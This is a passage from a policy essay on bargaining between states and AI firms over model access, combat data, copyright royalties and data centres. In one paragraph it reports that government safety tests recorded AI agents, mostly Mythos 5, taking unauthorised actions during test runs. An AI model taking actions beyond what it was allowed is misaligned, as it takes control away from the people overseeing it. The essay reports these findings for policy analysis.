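However, lawyers told the press that the AI Act exempts research, including testing, and both incidents happened during testing. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can ask about a model that firms sell in Europe but has a much weaker claim to know what the model did in testing before its release. The companies might still answer to stay on good terms with their regulator.

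The Commission also has to trust much of what firms tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups note that the strictest duties depend on what firms declare about themselves. They ask the EU to develop ways to check claims about compute and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. Fines are unlikely to come quickly. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's earlier law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

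### British testing without a law

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department and cannot require any company to submit a model. Companies have worked with it mainly because it is good at testing.

Anthropic benefited from giving the AI Security Institute access to Mythos, because the institute's April study independently supported Anthropic's claim that the model was too dangerous to release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.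 The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one.

The institute has received more than documents. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it did not offer to the public, internal security information and data about its safeguards. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. The EU could ask for much of this under Articles 91 and 92, but the British testers got it while the company could still easily change the model.

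The arrangement also survived the American order. While ENISA was still waiting in July, the institute was testing Mythos 5 (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September. The Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access, and British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

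Anthropic gave no public reason. The institute's July tests may have contributed. In 10 of 122 test runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some outside security tests and tightened its controls. That could explain the decision without any political motive, but it doesn't explain why American testers got the model. A company might also prefer testers who publish less about its failures, but OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release even though the institute had also reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents.

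OpenAI's cooperation then came into doubt as well. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the institute.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for artists' rights over AI, wrote that an institute that depends on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. The EU's experience only partly supports this. Its law got it more information about the incidents, but on 10 September ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 either. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy group, thought the deeper problem was that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If he is right, a British law would have the same weakness as the European one whenever the United States objected.

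### Why the EU got access

The EU's own law, American clearance and the companies' interests could each explain why ENISA got access to Mythos 5. Comparing the EU with Britain helps separate these explanations, because Britain dealt with the same companies and the same home state but had no such law.

| Model | American limits | United Kingdom, no power to compel | EU, enforcement powers from 2 August |
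|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | None known | Tested in April | Offer at the end of May |
| Mythos 5, June | Ban on foreigners until 30 June, then approved American organisations only | Testing by July | ENISA testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Selected American organisations only | No test before release | No access by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | None reported | Tested before release | ENISA access about a week after release |

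The timing suggests that the law may have helped the EU get access. Regnier said in May that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once its powers began, and ENISA had the model within six weeks of their start. A company that expects a regulator to gain such powers has good reason to cooperate early. But Britain got access to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra sooner without such a law, and the EU had not obtained Mythos 5.1 despite having one. The EU's powers were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for access, though they may have sped up the talks or improved the terms.

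The need for American clearance explains the interruption in June, and perhaps why American organisations had Mythos 5.1 in early September but Britain and the EU did not. It explains less of the rest of the EU's wait, because no export order was in force in April or May, and Britain's tests in July show that a foreign government could get Mythos 5 while Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. But Washington may have made an exception for Britain, a close intelligence partner, in which case the EU might have been waiting for permission all summer.

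The companies' interests best explain the events of May. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same EU law and had the same home state, and no American order blocked either of them, but at first only OpenAI volunteered. OpenAI could win goodwill from European governments at its rival's expense. Anthropic made an offer about three weeks later. The EU's ability to turn to a second supplier may have mattered, as Libya's did. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public, and a quarrel with the EU could have made that harder.

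The difficulty is that a company's interests can explain almost any decision after the fact, including Anthropic's decisions to hold back Mythos Preview in April, offer it in June and hold back version 5.1 in September. The comparison with OpenAI is also imperfect, because Mythos may have been more dangerous to share than OpenAI's model.

The companies probably decided whether to share a model based on their own interests, and American decisions limited which foreigners could have it and when. There is little direct evidence that the AI Act led to ENISA's access, though the Act clearly got the Commission more information.

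### What evidence would settle the question

The agreement between Anthropic and ENISA would be the best evidence of how much the law mattered. If Anthropic signed it after a formal demand, or if its terms refer to the AI Act, the Commission's powers deserve more of the credit. The Commission has not said whether political pressure made any difference.

Washington's letters to Anthropic could show whether the government or the company limited Mythos 5 to American organisations, whether Britain had an exemption, and when Washington cleared ENISA. If Washington cleared ENISA only in early September, it caused most of the delay. If it did so by July, Anthropic and the EU caused the delay after that.

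Later models will provide more evidence about what determines access. If the AI Office gets a restricted model that Anthropic has refused to Britain, EU law is the most likely reason. If both the EU and Britain get each new model on the day Washington allows it, US clearance matters most. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep treating the same government differently under the same rules, the companies' own choices matter most.

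According to Techzine, the Commission and ENISA are also drawing up a plan for access to advanced models, and the EU's research centre is helping to build a secure testing platform that should be ready by the end of 2026. The platform would remove one reason for delay, and if the lack of a safe place to test Mythos was the main one, ENISA should get the next such model much faster.

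## Data as the state's side of a deal: Ukraine and India

The European Union could back its requests for model access with a large market and a law. Ukraine has no comparable power over AI firms, but it has years of recordings of drone warfare that developers of military AI want. In India, publishers, musicians and film studios own much of the data that AI firms want, and a government panel has proposed that firms train on all of it and pay a share of their revenue.

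### What Ukraine offers and what it wants back

Since Russia's February 2022 invasion, Ukraine has systematically logged combat statistics and gathered millions of hours of drone footage, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called this data one of the country's "cards" in negotiations. On 12 March he announced that allies and companies could train AI models on it. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) describes a dataset of millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights.

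The footage matters because many drone missions fail when the enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. A drone that can recognise and follow its target by itself does not need the link, but developers need many labelled pictures of real targets to train it. Drone operators with combat experience have labelled Ukraine's footage, which includes vehicles and people trying to escape.

*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains why richer countries can't easily collect the same material. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, but the navy captures only a tiny part of it. The United States and Israel have combat data, but most of it comes from overhead surveillance and from fighting much weaker opponents. No exercise reproduces a long war between two armies that both use drones on a huge scale.

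In return, Ukraine wants better weapons sooner. In Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development* (2026), Fedorov describes the exchange as real data for partners and faster systems for Ukraine. Steckler and Winter-Levy think Kyiv's immediate aim is to keep American military support. They also point out that Ukraine depends too much on its stronger partner to credibly threaten to withhold the data altogether.

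It is hard to tell how much Ukraine has gained from its data so far, because it also has cheap interceptor drones to offer. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has demanded funding and technology from Gulf states in exchange for help against Iranian drones, and those states mainly wanted Ukraine's weapons and experience. Most models trained on the footage are also likely to be small vision systems for drones, so the case is only indirect evidence about bargaining with OpenAI or Anthropic.

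### Training on data that stays with the state

Ukraine lets partners train on the videos but not take them away. A centre in the defence ministry manages the datasets, so Ukraine can change or withdraw a partner's permission at any time.

Ukrainian companies already work in a similar way. The Brave1 Dataroom, a secure computing environment that opened in January 2026, holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, describes companies using it to develop drones that detect and intercept other drones.

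If a state hands over a copy of its data, the recipient can train as many models as it likes, combine the data with other material and pass copies on. The state can forbid this in a contract, but it will struggle to check whether the recipient complies. If training happens inside the state's own system instead, the developer brings its model to the data and leaves with the trained model. The developer then has to come back to train on next year's data.

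This protects the footage better than it protects what the model has learned from it. A partner could use its trained model to label footage from its own drones, building a dataset that reduces its need for Ukraine's. Ukraine also cannot recall the model unless the partner runs it on Ukrainian state machines.

Controlled training also suits small models better than frontier ones. A vision model for a drone is easy to bring into a ministry's system. A frontier AI firm would have to put the parameters of its most valuable product on a foreign government's computers, and might fear theft. It would probably ask for a copy of the data instead, and the state would lose the protection of controlled training.

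Ukraine's control also depends on a foreign company. The Dataroom runs on software from Palantir, an American firm, according to the Ukrainian government site Digital State. Washington could therefore put pressure on the system through Palantir, much as it interrupted access to Anthropic's models in June.

### A one-off archive and a yearly stream

A copper smelter uses up the ore it buys and has to buy more, but an AI developer can keep reusing a dataset it has copied. The state still has the original and, unlike with ore, can sell it to others. But it loses its leverage over that developer once it delivers the data, because it can no longer threaten to withhold it. India's panel called control over copied works "irrecoverable", because a developer can remove the details that identify the owner and transform the content.

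A state keeps its leverage only if the developer needs new data and the state alone can supply it. Suppose a developer gains 60 a year from a model trained on a state's data, and that the data keep a fraction *k* of their value from one year to the next. In the case of a stream, each year's delivery makes up for the value that the older data have lost. If the state stops supplying data, then in the *n*th year afterwards the developer loses

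60 × (1 − *kⁿ*).

| What the state supplies | *k* | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 2 | Loss in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One archive that never goes out of date | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A yearly stream that ages slowly | 0.9 | 6 | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| A yearly stream that ages quickly | 0.5 | 30 | 45 | 52.5 |

The losses limit what the state can charge for continued supply. Over three years, the developer would pay at most about 128 for the fast-ageing stream and 34 for the slow one. It would pay nothing more for the archive after delivery, so the state has to get its whole price beforehand.

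Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that Ukraine's leverage is limited because battlefield data lose value as the character of war changes. While the war continues, however, this loss of value means that partners keep coming back for new data. The drones still produce terabytes of it every day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. If the fighting stopped and the data lost half their value each year, the archive would be worth a quarter as much after two years. Ukraine's data therefore give it the most leverage during the war, when it is least able to refuse its allies' requests.

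Other states could look for their own data streams. Steckler and Winter-Levy suggest sensor data from German and Japanese factories, which might help train robots. Companies own that data, so the governments would first have to persuade or compel them to take part. Old tax files or a national library's scanned books are more like the archive in the table.

### India's proposal for a compulsory licence

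India's panel, set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) in April 2025, tried to solve the harder problem of getting paid for data that AI firms have already copied. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), published that December, recommends a new law with these main terms.

- AI developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they have lawful access, without asking. They would still have to pay to get behind a paywall. Owners could not refuse.
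- Each developer would pay a yearly royalty, a fixed percentage of its gross global revenue from AI systems trained on such works. It would owe nothing until a system earned money.
- A committee appointed by the government would set the percentage and review it every three years, and anyone affected could challenge the rate in court.
- The royalty would also apply to models that firms have already trained and are selling.
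- One non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to copyright societies, which would pay the owners who had registered their works.

The royalty would apply to Indian start-ups as well as to OpenAI and Google. The electronics and IT ministry suggested exempting firms below a minimum revenue, but most of the panel thought this unnecessary because a firm with little revenue would pay little.

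A yearly royalty avoids the weakness of a one-off sale because it brings in money for as long as the model earns revenue. But India would depend on the law to collect it, because the firms have already copied much of the data they wanted. The panel notes that public collections such as Common Crawl hold much of the internet. India's remaining threat is to make business in the country difficult for firms that don't pay.

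The strength of that threat depends heavily on whether the royalty applies to global or Indian revenue. The panel proposed no percentage, but it cited an Indian case in which radio stations paid music owners 2 per cent of their advertising revenue. Suppose an AI firm earns $40 billion a year worldwide, including $1 billion from India. A 2 per cent royalty on global revenue would be $800 million, or four-fifths of its Indian sales. The firm might well leave India rather than pay, if leaving would end its liability. The same rate on Indian revenue alone would cost $20 million, which the firm could easily afford. If ten countries each charged 2 per cent of global revenue, the firm would owe a fifth of its worldwide revenue.

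The panel acknowledges that enforcing the royalty would be harder when both the developer and the training are outside India. The royalty would also require a definition of which revenue comes from an AI system, for instance when a company sells a chatbot as part of a larger software package. Indian telephone operators and the government argued for sixteen years over a similar definition.

### Objections from both sides

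Most of the technology companies the panel consulted wanted a law letting them train on copyrighted works without paying. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, had members on the panel and dissented from its recommendation. It called the fee a "tax or levy on innovation" and proposed that developers train for free unless copyright owners opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The panel replied that small creators often would not know they could opt out, and could not check whether developers had complied.

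The publishers, broadcasters and music companies objected for the opposite reason. All those consulted wanted voluntary licences, which would let each owner negotiate a price or refuse. The compulsory licence would remove the right to refuse, which is the only bargaining power that owners have over future works. Agrawal (2026) argues in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper* that the licence would harm the owners it is meant to help. The US Copyright Office, which the panel cites, prefers collective licensing partly because royalty rates fixed by law become hard to undo.

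The publishers' case is strongest for large news groups, which could probably negotiate their own deals because AI firms may want their fresh reporting every day. A poet or a small-town photographer could not negotiate such a deal, and would have a better chance of being paid under the panel's plan.

### The Delhi ruling and the stalled reform

In July 2026 the Delhi High Court gave AI firms a strong reason to resist any royalty. The news agency ANI had asked the court to stop OpenAI from using its articles while ANI's copyright lawsuit continued. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July. He found provisionally that OpenAI's training on the articles was fair dealing, a use that existing copyright law allows without permission. According to Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*,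 it was the first Indian decision on whether such training infringes copyright.

The judge thought developing a language model would be uneconomic if it required licences from many sources. He added that an injunction would hurt Indian developers and the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them for free. For the same reasons, the government would find it awkward to shut out a firm that refused to pay the panel's royalty.

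ANI appealed, and the court listed a hearing for 8 September (Jha, *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*). Almost every major Indian media house had joined the case through a publishers' association. Until a higher court decides otherwise, AI firms can point to a ruling that suggests they may train on public news articles for free. Parliament could still require them to pay, but it would have to amend the Copyright Act.

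The government has made little visible progress towards that. The panel took comments on its proposal until 6 February 2026, according to CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*. The panel had also promised a second paper that month, on whether AI-generated works can be copyrighted. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the panel had still not prepared it.

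### Substitutes, low prices and privacy

Developers can replace some real data with computer-generated synthetic data. Steckler and Winter-Levy think synthetic combat data are not yet a reliable substitute, but are improving quickly. In the example above, if synthetic data let the developer earn 45 a year without the state's help, it could lose at most 15 a year, however fast the real data aged. India's panel had a related concern that established AI firms could use their existing models to produce training material, while new firms would have to pay for licences.

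The price of any single dataset also tends to be low because developers have so many others. The panel cites Sy Damle, a former US Copyright Office official, who told Congress that no individual owner could demand more than a nominal payment. The panel also estimates that the internet may hold the work of a billion copyright owners. If all of them registered, each would receive 80 cents of the $800 million in the earlier example.

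A state can get a better deal if it controls a whole category of data that developers cannot find elsewhere, as Ukraine does. Text in some of India's less widely spoken languages might also be scarce enough that developers would pay for it, but with a compulsory licence India would give up the power to withhold it.

Privacy limits what a state can promise. Ukraine's data show how people as well as machines behave on the battlefield, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Ukraine almost certainly did not ask Russian soldiers for consent. In peacetime the duties are stricter. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) covers the legal obligations of companies that use AI, including their duties under India's 2023 data protection law. A copyright licence would not remove those obligations, because the owner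 of an article cannot consent on behalf of the people it describes.

Controlled training reduces the privacy risk because fewer copies of the data exist, but it does not remove the risk. A government might let a firm train on hospital records, and a court might later rule that patients should have been asked for consent. The government could then cut off the firm's access to the records, but it could not easily remove what the firm's model had learned from them.

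## How AI bargains differ from mines, wells and telephone networks

The El Teniente copper mine in Chile opened in 1904 and was still worth nationalising in 1971. An asset that lasts that long gives a host state time to learn the industry, wait for a better market and press its demands again. Data such as combat footage may lose most of its value within a few years. AI chips also last only a few years, and the models that run on them don't have to enter the host country.

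The table compares the older cases with the AI bargains of 2025 and 2026. It includes Mexico's car industry, where bargaining power moved the opposite way from Vernon's prediction.

| Case | Sunk asset and who paid | How long it lasts | Who controls the technology | Could the host turn to someone else? | What the home state could block | Which way leverage moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, Chile | Mines; Kennecott and Anaconda | Decades | The companies, then Chilean staff too | Yes, it ran the mines itself | Loans and credit | To the host, over existing mines |
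| Oil, Iran | Wells and a refinery; Anglo-Iranian | Decades | The majors, which also had the tankers | Hardly | Trade and bank accounts | To the firms |
| Oil, Libya | Wells; twenty-one companies | Decades | The companies, in competition | Yes | Little, and it didn't try | To the host, until supply recovered |
| Diamonds, Botswana | Mines; De Beers, later with the state | Decades | De Beers, with the state learning | Partly, through its own sales | Little | To the host, slowly |
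| Telephones, Jamaica | Cables and exchanges; Cable and Wireless | Years to decades | The company, then rivals too | Yes, from about 1998 | Little | To the host |
| Telephones, India | Networks; mostly Indian operators | Years to decades | Equipment makers | Only a few large operators | Does not apply | To the host in court, then partly back |
| Cars, Mexico | Factories; foreign car makers | Decades | The car makers, abroad | Mainly before entry | Trade and investment | To the firms after entry |
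| Data centre, UAE | Buildings, largely the host; chips, probably the operators | Buildings, many years; chips, about three to six | Nvidia and OpenAI | Other American tenants; China, at a price | Chips, support and models | To Washington more than to host or firm |
| Data centres, Kenya and Britain | Almost nothing | – | Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia | Smaller cloud suppliers | Chips and models | None; the firms stopped cheaply |
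| Model access, EU and Britain | Nothing | A few months per model | Anthropic and OpenAI | A rival firm or open-weight models | Access itself | Changed with each release |
| Combat data, Ukraine | Footage; the state | A few years at most | Partners, and Palantir for the platform | Several partners | Weapons and software | With the state while the war lasts |
| Copyrighted works, India | Text, music and film; the owners | Long | AI firms | Other AI firms | Models | To the firms so far |

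Bargaining power shifted to the host state in Chile, Libya, Botswana and Jamaica. In all four, a company had sunk its own money in a durable asset, and the host could manage to some degree without that company. Iran had the durable asset but could not sell its oil alone. None of the AI bargains yet meets both conditions.

### What a data centre is made of

Most of the money in an AI data centre goes on equipment. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, gave a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including buildings, cooling, labour and land. For a typical American site, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, published in May 2026, puts the up-front cost of one gigawatt at $38 billion and the servers' share of the total cost of ownership at 60 per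 cent. *AI Data Center Capex Breakdown and Future Outlook*, from the market research firm TrendForce, puts servers at about 60 per cent of capital spending and forecasts that the share will rise.

Epoch AI's 2026 model spreads the up-front cost over the life of each part. According to Epoch AI, each dollar spent on servers and networks costs about 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the facility costs 13 cents, because buildings last longer. The site costs $8.5 billion a year in all, including $0.9 billion to run it. If *E* is the up-front cost of the equipment in billions, then, leaving land aside,

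0.24*E* + 0.13(38 − *E*) + 0.9 = 8.5,

which gives an *E* of about 24. That leaves about $14 billion for the buildings and power works, or a little over a third.

These proportions make it more likely that the UAE paid for the buildings in Abu Dhabi and the American operators paid for the chips. Between 32 and 36 per cent of a $30 billion site is $9 billion to $11 billion, close to the $8 billion to $10 billion that Axios' source gave for Emirati spending there.

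### How long chips stay useful

Estimates of a chip's useful life range from one year to six. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, gives the shortest, at one to three years. Chris Brightman, who runs the investment firm Research Affiliates, estimates about three years, compared with 40 to 45 for steel mills and railway tracks. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports his calculation that Nvidia's H100 chip earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

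The companies that own the chips assume they last longer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says five to six years, but *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) points out that Amazon had already cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because technology was advancing faster. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that AI chips stay useful much longer than the critics claim.

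Prices in 2026 support the longer estimates. The H100 came out in 2022, and at the world average rent in May 2026 it would still have earned about $64,000 in a full year. Large buyers pay much less, but a fourth-year loss is hard to reconcile with rents at that level. Older chips keep earning while compute is scarce, so Brightman may still prove right if supply catches up.

Chips become obsolete mainly because newer ones do far more work with the same electricity, not because they wear out. A company that is short of power therefore has to replace them quickly. A host with spare electricity could keep old chips running longer, so a seized data centre might be worth more to the host than a similar one would be to an American cloud company.

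### A seized site that loses value

In the first section's worked example, a host that could earn 25 a year by running a seized project alone needed a share of at least 32.5 to stay in the deal. That calculation assumed that the project would keep earning 25 for ever, which is roughly true of a large mine. Suppose instead that it is a data centre, and that without new chips and models it loses 30 per cent of its earning power each year. The host earns 25 × 0.7 = 17.5 in the first year after the seizure, 12.25 in the second, and so on. With money next year worth 0.9 as much as money today, those earnings are worth

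25 × (0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = 25 × 0.63/0.37 ≈ 42.6.

The host also takes 100 in the year of the seizure, which brings the total to 142.6. The smallest share that keeps the host in the deal is a tenth of that, about 14.3.

| Earning power lost each year | Value of seizing the site | Smallest share that keeps the host in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 325 | 32.5 |
| 10% | 206.6 | 20.7 |
| 15% | 181.4 | 18.1 |
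| 30% | 142.6 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 120.5 | 12.0 |

A share of 30 would not be enough to keep the host to a deal over a mine, but it is more than twice what the firm has to pay to keep the host to the deal over this data centre. The dispute about chip lifetimes matters less than it seems, because even a 10 per cent yearly loss removes more than half of the difference between a mine and a site that loses 30 per cent a year.

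The loss depends on the host being unable to buy replacement chips. A host that could order new ones at the market price and earned 25 after paying for them would be back at 32.5. An American export control therefore protects the firm's investment even if Washington adopted it for military reasons.

The firm also gets a chance to leave each time its chips need replacing. The original project cost 150 to build, and once the firm had spent that money, the host could take 15 more a year without driving it away. If 64 per cent of the 150 went on chips, only 54 is still sunk when they need replacing, and the extra amount the host can take falls to about 5 a year. Where the host paid for the buildings, as in Abu Dhabi, the firm may have nothing sunk at that point.

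Hosts also benefit from data centres being poor targets for seizure. A firm that fears seizure builds less, as Kennecott did in Chile. A host's promise to leave a data centre alone is easier to believe, so a poor or politically unstable country may attract one even if it could not attract a mine. The host should then ask for what it wants early, because it can't expect to get much more later.

### What happened in manufacturing

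Factories are a closer comparison to AI than mines are, because foreign manufacturers often bring technology that they keep improving. Kobrin tested the bargaining model on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Outcomes depended on bargaining power, but power did not shift towards the host as it had in mining and oil. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature and the factory was not closely tied to the company's plants elsewhere. Where the technology kept changing and production was spreading across borders, the company lost power very slowly and could even gain it.

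Kobrin measured success by the company's ownership share, which can mislead. His own example is a company that holds 60 per cent of a subsidiary. If the company wanted 100 per cent and the host wanted it to have 50, it got a fifth of the disputed share. If it wanted 66 and the host wanted 40, it got more than three-quarters. His study also compares countries and industries, so it doesn't directly track how any one bargain changed over time.

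Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, followed companies over time and found that the bargain obsolesced in Indian manufacturing over fifteen years. An Indian law in force from 1974 required foreign companies without sophisticated technology to cut their ownership to 40 per cent. American companies gave up more ownership than British and other European ones.

This counts against a simple reading of Kobrin, in which Vernon's model does not apply to factories. But the Indian evidence supports him on technology. As Eden and colleagues summarise it, companies with more advanced technology and larger investments kept more of their ownership. Some could also refuse to comply, as IBM did when it left India in 1977. It later returned and employed a very large workforce there. India's law worked best on companies whose products others could make.

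Vachani also distinguished success in one negotiation from the trend over several. A government may get good terms for one AI model and still depend more heavily on the supplier a few years later.

*Agenda Setting and Bargaining Power* (Bennett and Sharpe, 1979) uses the Mexican car industry to explain why a host's power can decline after entry. From 1960 to 1964, Mexico wanted foreign companies to make cars there instead of assembling imported kits, and it demanded that 60 per cent of each car, by cost, be Mexican. Making cars for a market of 65,000 vehicles a year was inefficient, but no company wanted to leave Mexico to its rivals. Eighteen firms applied, and the 60 per cent rule was hardly an issue in the talks.

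The Mexican government failed to limit the number of companies. Its planners wanted three to five, so that each could produce on a reasonable scale, but it admitted ten. The American ambassador warned the industry minister that Washington would look unfavourably on the exclusion of American firms. Japan, which bought about 70 per cent of Mexico's cotton exports, threatened to buy less unless Mexico admitted Nissan. Mexico approved Nissan two years after the deadline.

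Some Mexican officials thought Japan was bluffing, since its textile mills could not easily replace Mexico's long-fibred cotton. But the finance and industry ministries were feuding and the president did not back a harder line, so Mexico did not use all the power it had. Once again, a home state had brought unrelated trade into the bargaining.

After the car makers entered Mexico, the state still needed their designs, so a threat to nationalise the factories was not credible. Bennett and Sharpe conclude that the state never again had the power to restructure the industry.

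Mexico kept some leverage. It made car makers export more from 1969, and *Transnational Corporations, Export Promotion Policies, and U.S.-Mexican Automotive Trade* describes a 1977 decree that raised the requirement significantly. The state could still ask more of its existing industry, but it could not undo its choice of ten companies.

The American firms also had an advantage before the talks began. Ford had assembled cars in Mexico since 1926, so it could warn that excluding it would leave owners without spare parts. AI firms are often in the same position, because a government's citizens may already use the product by the time it asks for something, as the Delhi judge noted about ChatGPT.

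### Dependence on the next model

A country needs a supplier less once it has what the supplier brought. Chile had the mines and had learned to run them, so Kennecott could offer only more capital. A supplier that keeps bringing something better can hold on to its bargaining power, because the host must consider what it would miss next year without the deal. Kobrin notes that even oil companies regained some of the power they had lost by drilling in deep water and other difficult places.

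AI models change much faster than car designs. A government that had negotiated only for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have been two versions behind by September. Each release starts a new negotiation in which the firm has something the government lacks, as Britain's testers found with Mythos 5.1.

Computing sites also fall behind quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a host that seized the world's largest site and could not expand it would, three years later, have about a thirty-fifth of the capacity of the largest site at that time. The seized site would still run hospital software, but the host could not use it to compete with the frontier firms.

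### Open-weight models as the alternative

An open-weight model changes this calculation because no one can withdraw it once it is on the host's machines. Every host also gets the next version, as long as the publisher keeps releasing weights. The AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skills. This suggests how large the gap might be, though it could be wider or narrower for other skills.

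Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to the newest models is worth 100 a year to a government, and that a model loses 5 per cent of its value for each month it lags behind. If the government were cut off and kept using its last model, that model would be worth 54 after one year and 29 after two. If it switched to open-weight models that stayed four to seven months behind, they would continue to be worth 70 to 81. The firm could therefore charge no more than about 19 to 30 a year for its lead. Without open-weight models, it could eventually charge most of the 100.

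The value of the lead depends on the task. A tax office that wants letters summarised would hardly notice a six-month delay, but a cyber-defence agency might lose its whole head start on attackers.

Open-weight models also need chips, but efficient ones need fewer, which helps a country with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. A host still has to get the chips, so an open-weight model protects it more from a decision by OpenAI than from an American export control.

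The host also relies on the publisher to keep releasing models. DeepSeek, which published one of the two models the institute tested, is Chinese, and Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Publishing models may help these firms win users, but nothing obliges them to continue. If they stopped, every host's outside option would start to become outdated, as a seized model would.

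Running open-weight models is still the best alternative hosts have for most government uses, and it costs little to prepare. In the worked example, a seized site that could run new open-weight models might lose 15 per cent of its earning power a year instead of 30, which raises the host's minimum share from 14.3 to 18.1. The gain is modest, and the share is still far below the 32.5 for a mine.

### Scarce power and large markets

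AI firms do need some things that only a particular location can supply. The Information, a technology news site, reports long waits for gas turbines, grid connections and local approval. A host that can quickly offer a site connected to the grid has something valuable, and Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of what it is worth.

A one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model uses about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8.34 cents each, that costs about $590 million, or 7 per cent of the site's total yearly cost. A host that cut the electricity price by a quarter would save the firm about $150 million a year. For a firm that already has $24 billion of equipment but no power, each month of delay wastes $400 million if the equipment lasts five years, or $670 million if it lasts three. A host that could connect the site six months sooner would save that firm $2.4 billion to $4 billion.

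Speed therefore matters far more to AI firms than low prices, which disadvantages states that advertise low electricity tariffs but can't supply the power. Kenya under President Ruto had cheap geothermal electricity in principle but didn't have a gigawatt to spare.

The host's advantage is greatest before it connects the site to the grid. Afterwards the firm has its electricity, and the host can only threaten to cut it off, which would also end the host's own income. The host may regain its advantage later, because a grid connection outlasts several generations of chips. If electricity is still scarce elsewhere, a host that owns the site can ask for more when the lease ends, as Botswana did when De Beers' licences expired. If the firm owns the site and the lease runs for decades, the host gives up this opportunity when it signs.

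A large market also gives a state the most bargaining power before firms enter it. Mexico got its 60 per cent rule because rival firms feared missing out on its market. AI firms have a similar rivalry. OpenAI offered the European Commission its security model while Anthropic's talks were stuck. But most AI firms entered their markets over the internet without asking anyone, so many governments never got to negotiate entry.

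New models partly make up for that. A state can legally attach conditions to each model before the firm sells it there, which gives states with large markets a new chance to bargain every few months. The EU has come closest to this, but a firm may skip a state with fewer customers or launch there late. Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic does not help host states either if the US government wants both firms to hold a model back.

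### The comparison with oil, and where it stops

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares the companies that sell "sovereign AI" to governments with the oil companies that worked in the Middle East before nationalisation. Aramco, then an American company in Saudi Arabia, hired historians and political scientists to present it as the king's partner in building a modern nation. Nvidia uses similar language about partnership and national leadership in technology. In both cases this language also suited the government, which could claim the progress as its own.

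The most useful parallel with these older industries concerns what host states could know about the companies' business. Anglo-Iranian calculated Iran's royalties with complicated formulas, which turned a dispute over who should control the oil into a technical one about calculations. The new contracts of the 1970s gave oil-producing states more formal authority, but many could not examine what the companies were doing. Botswana had the same difficulty with De Beers' Price Book. Cloud companies now sell European customers "sovereignty controls", such as encryption and local storage, but American law can still require the companies to hand over data.

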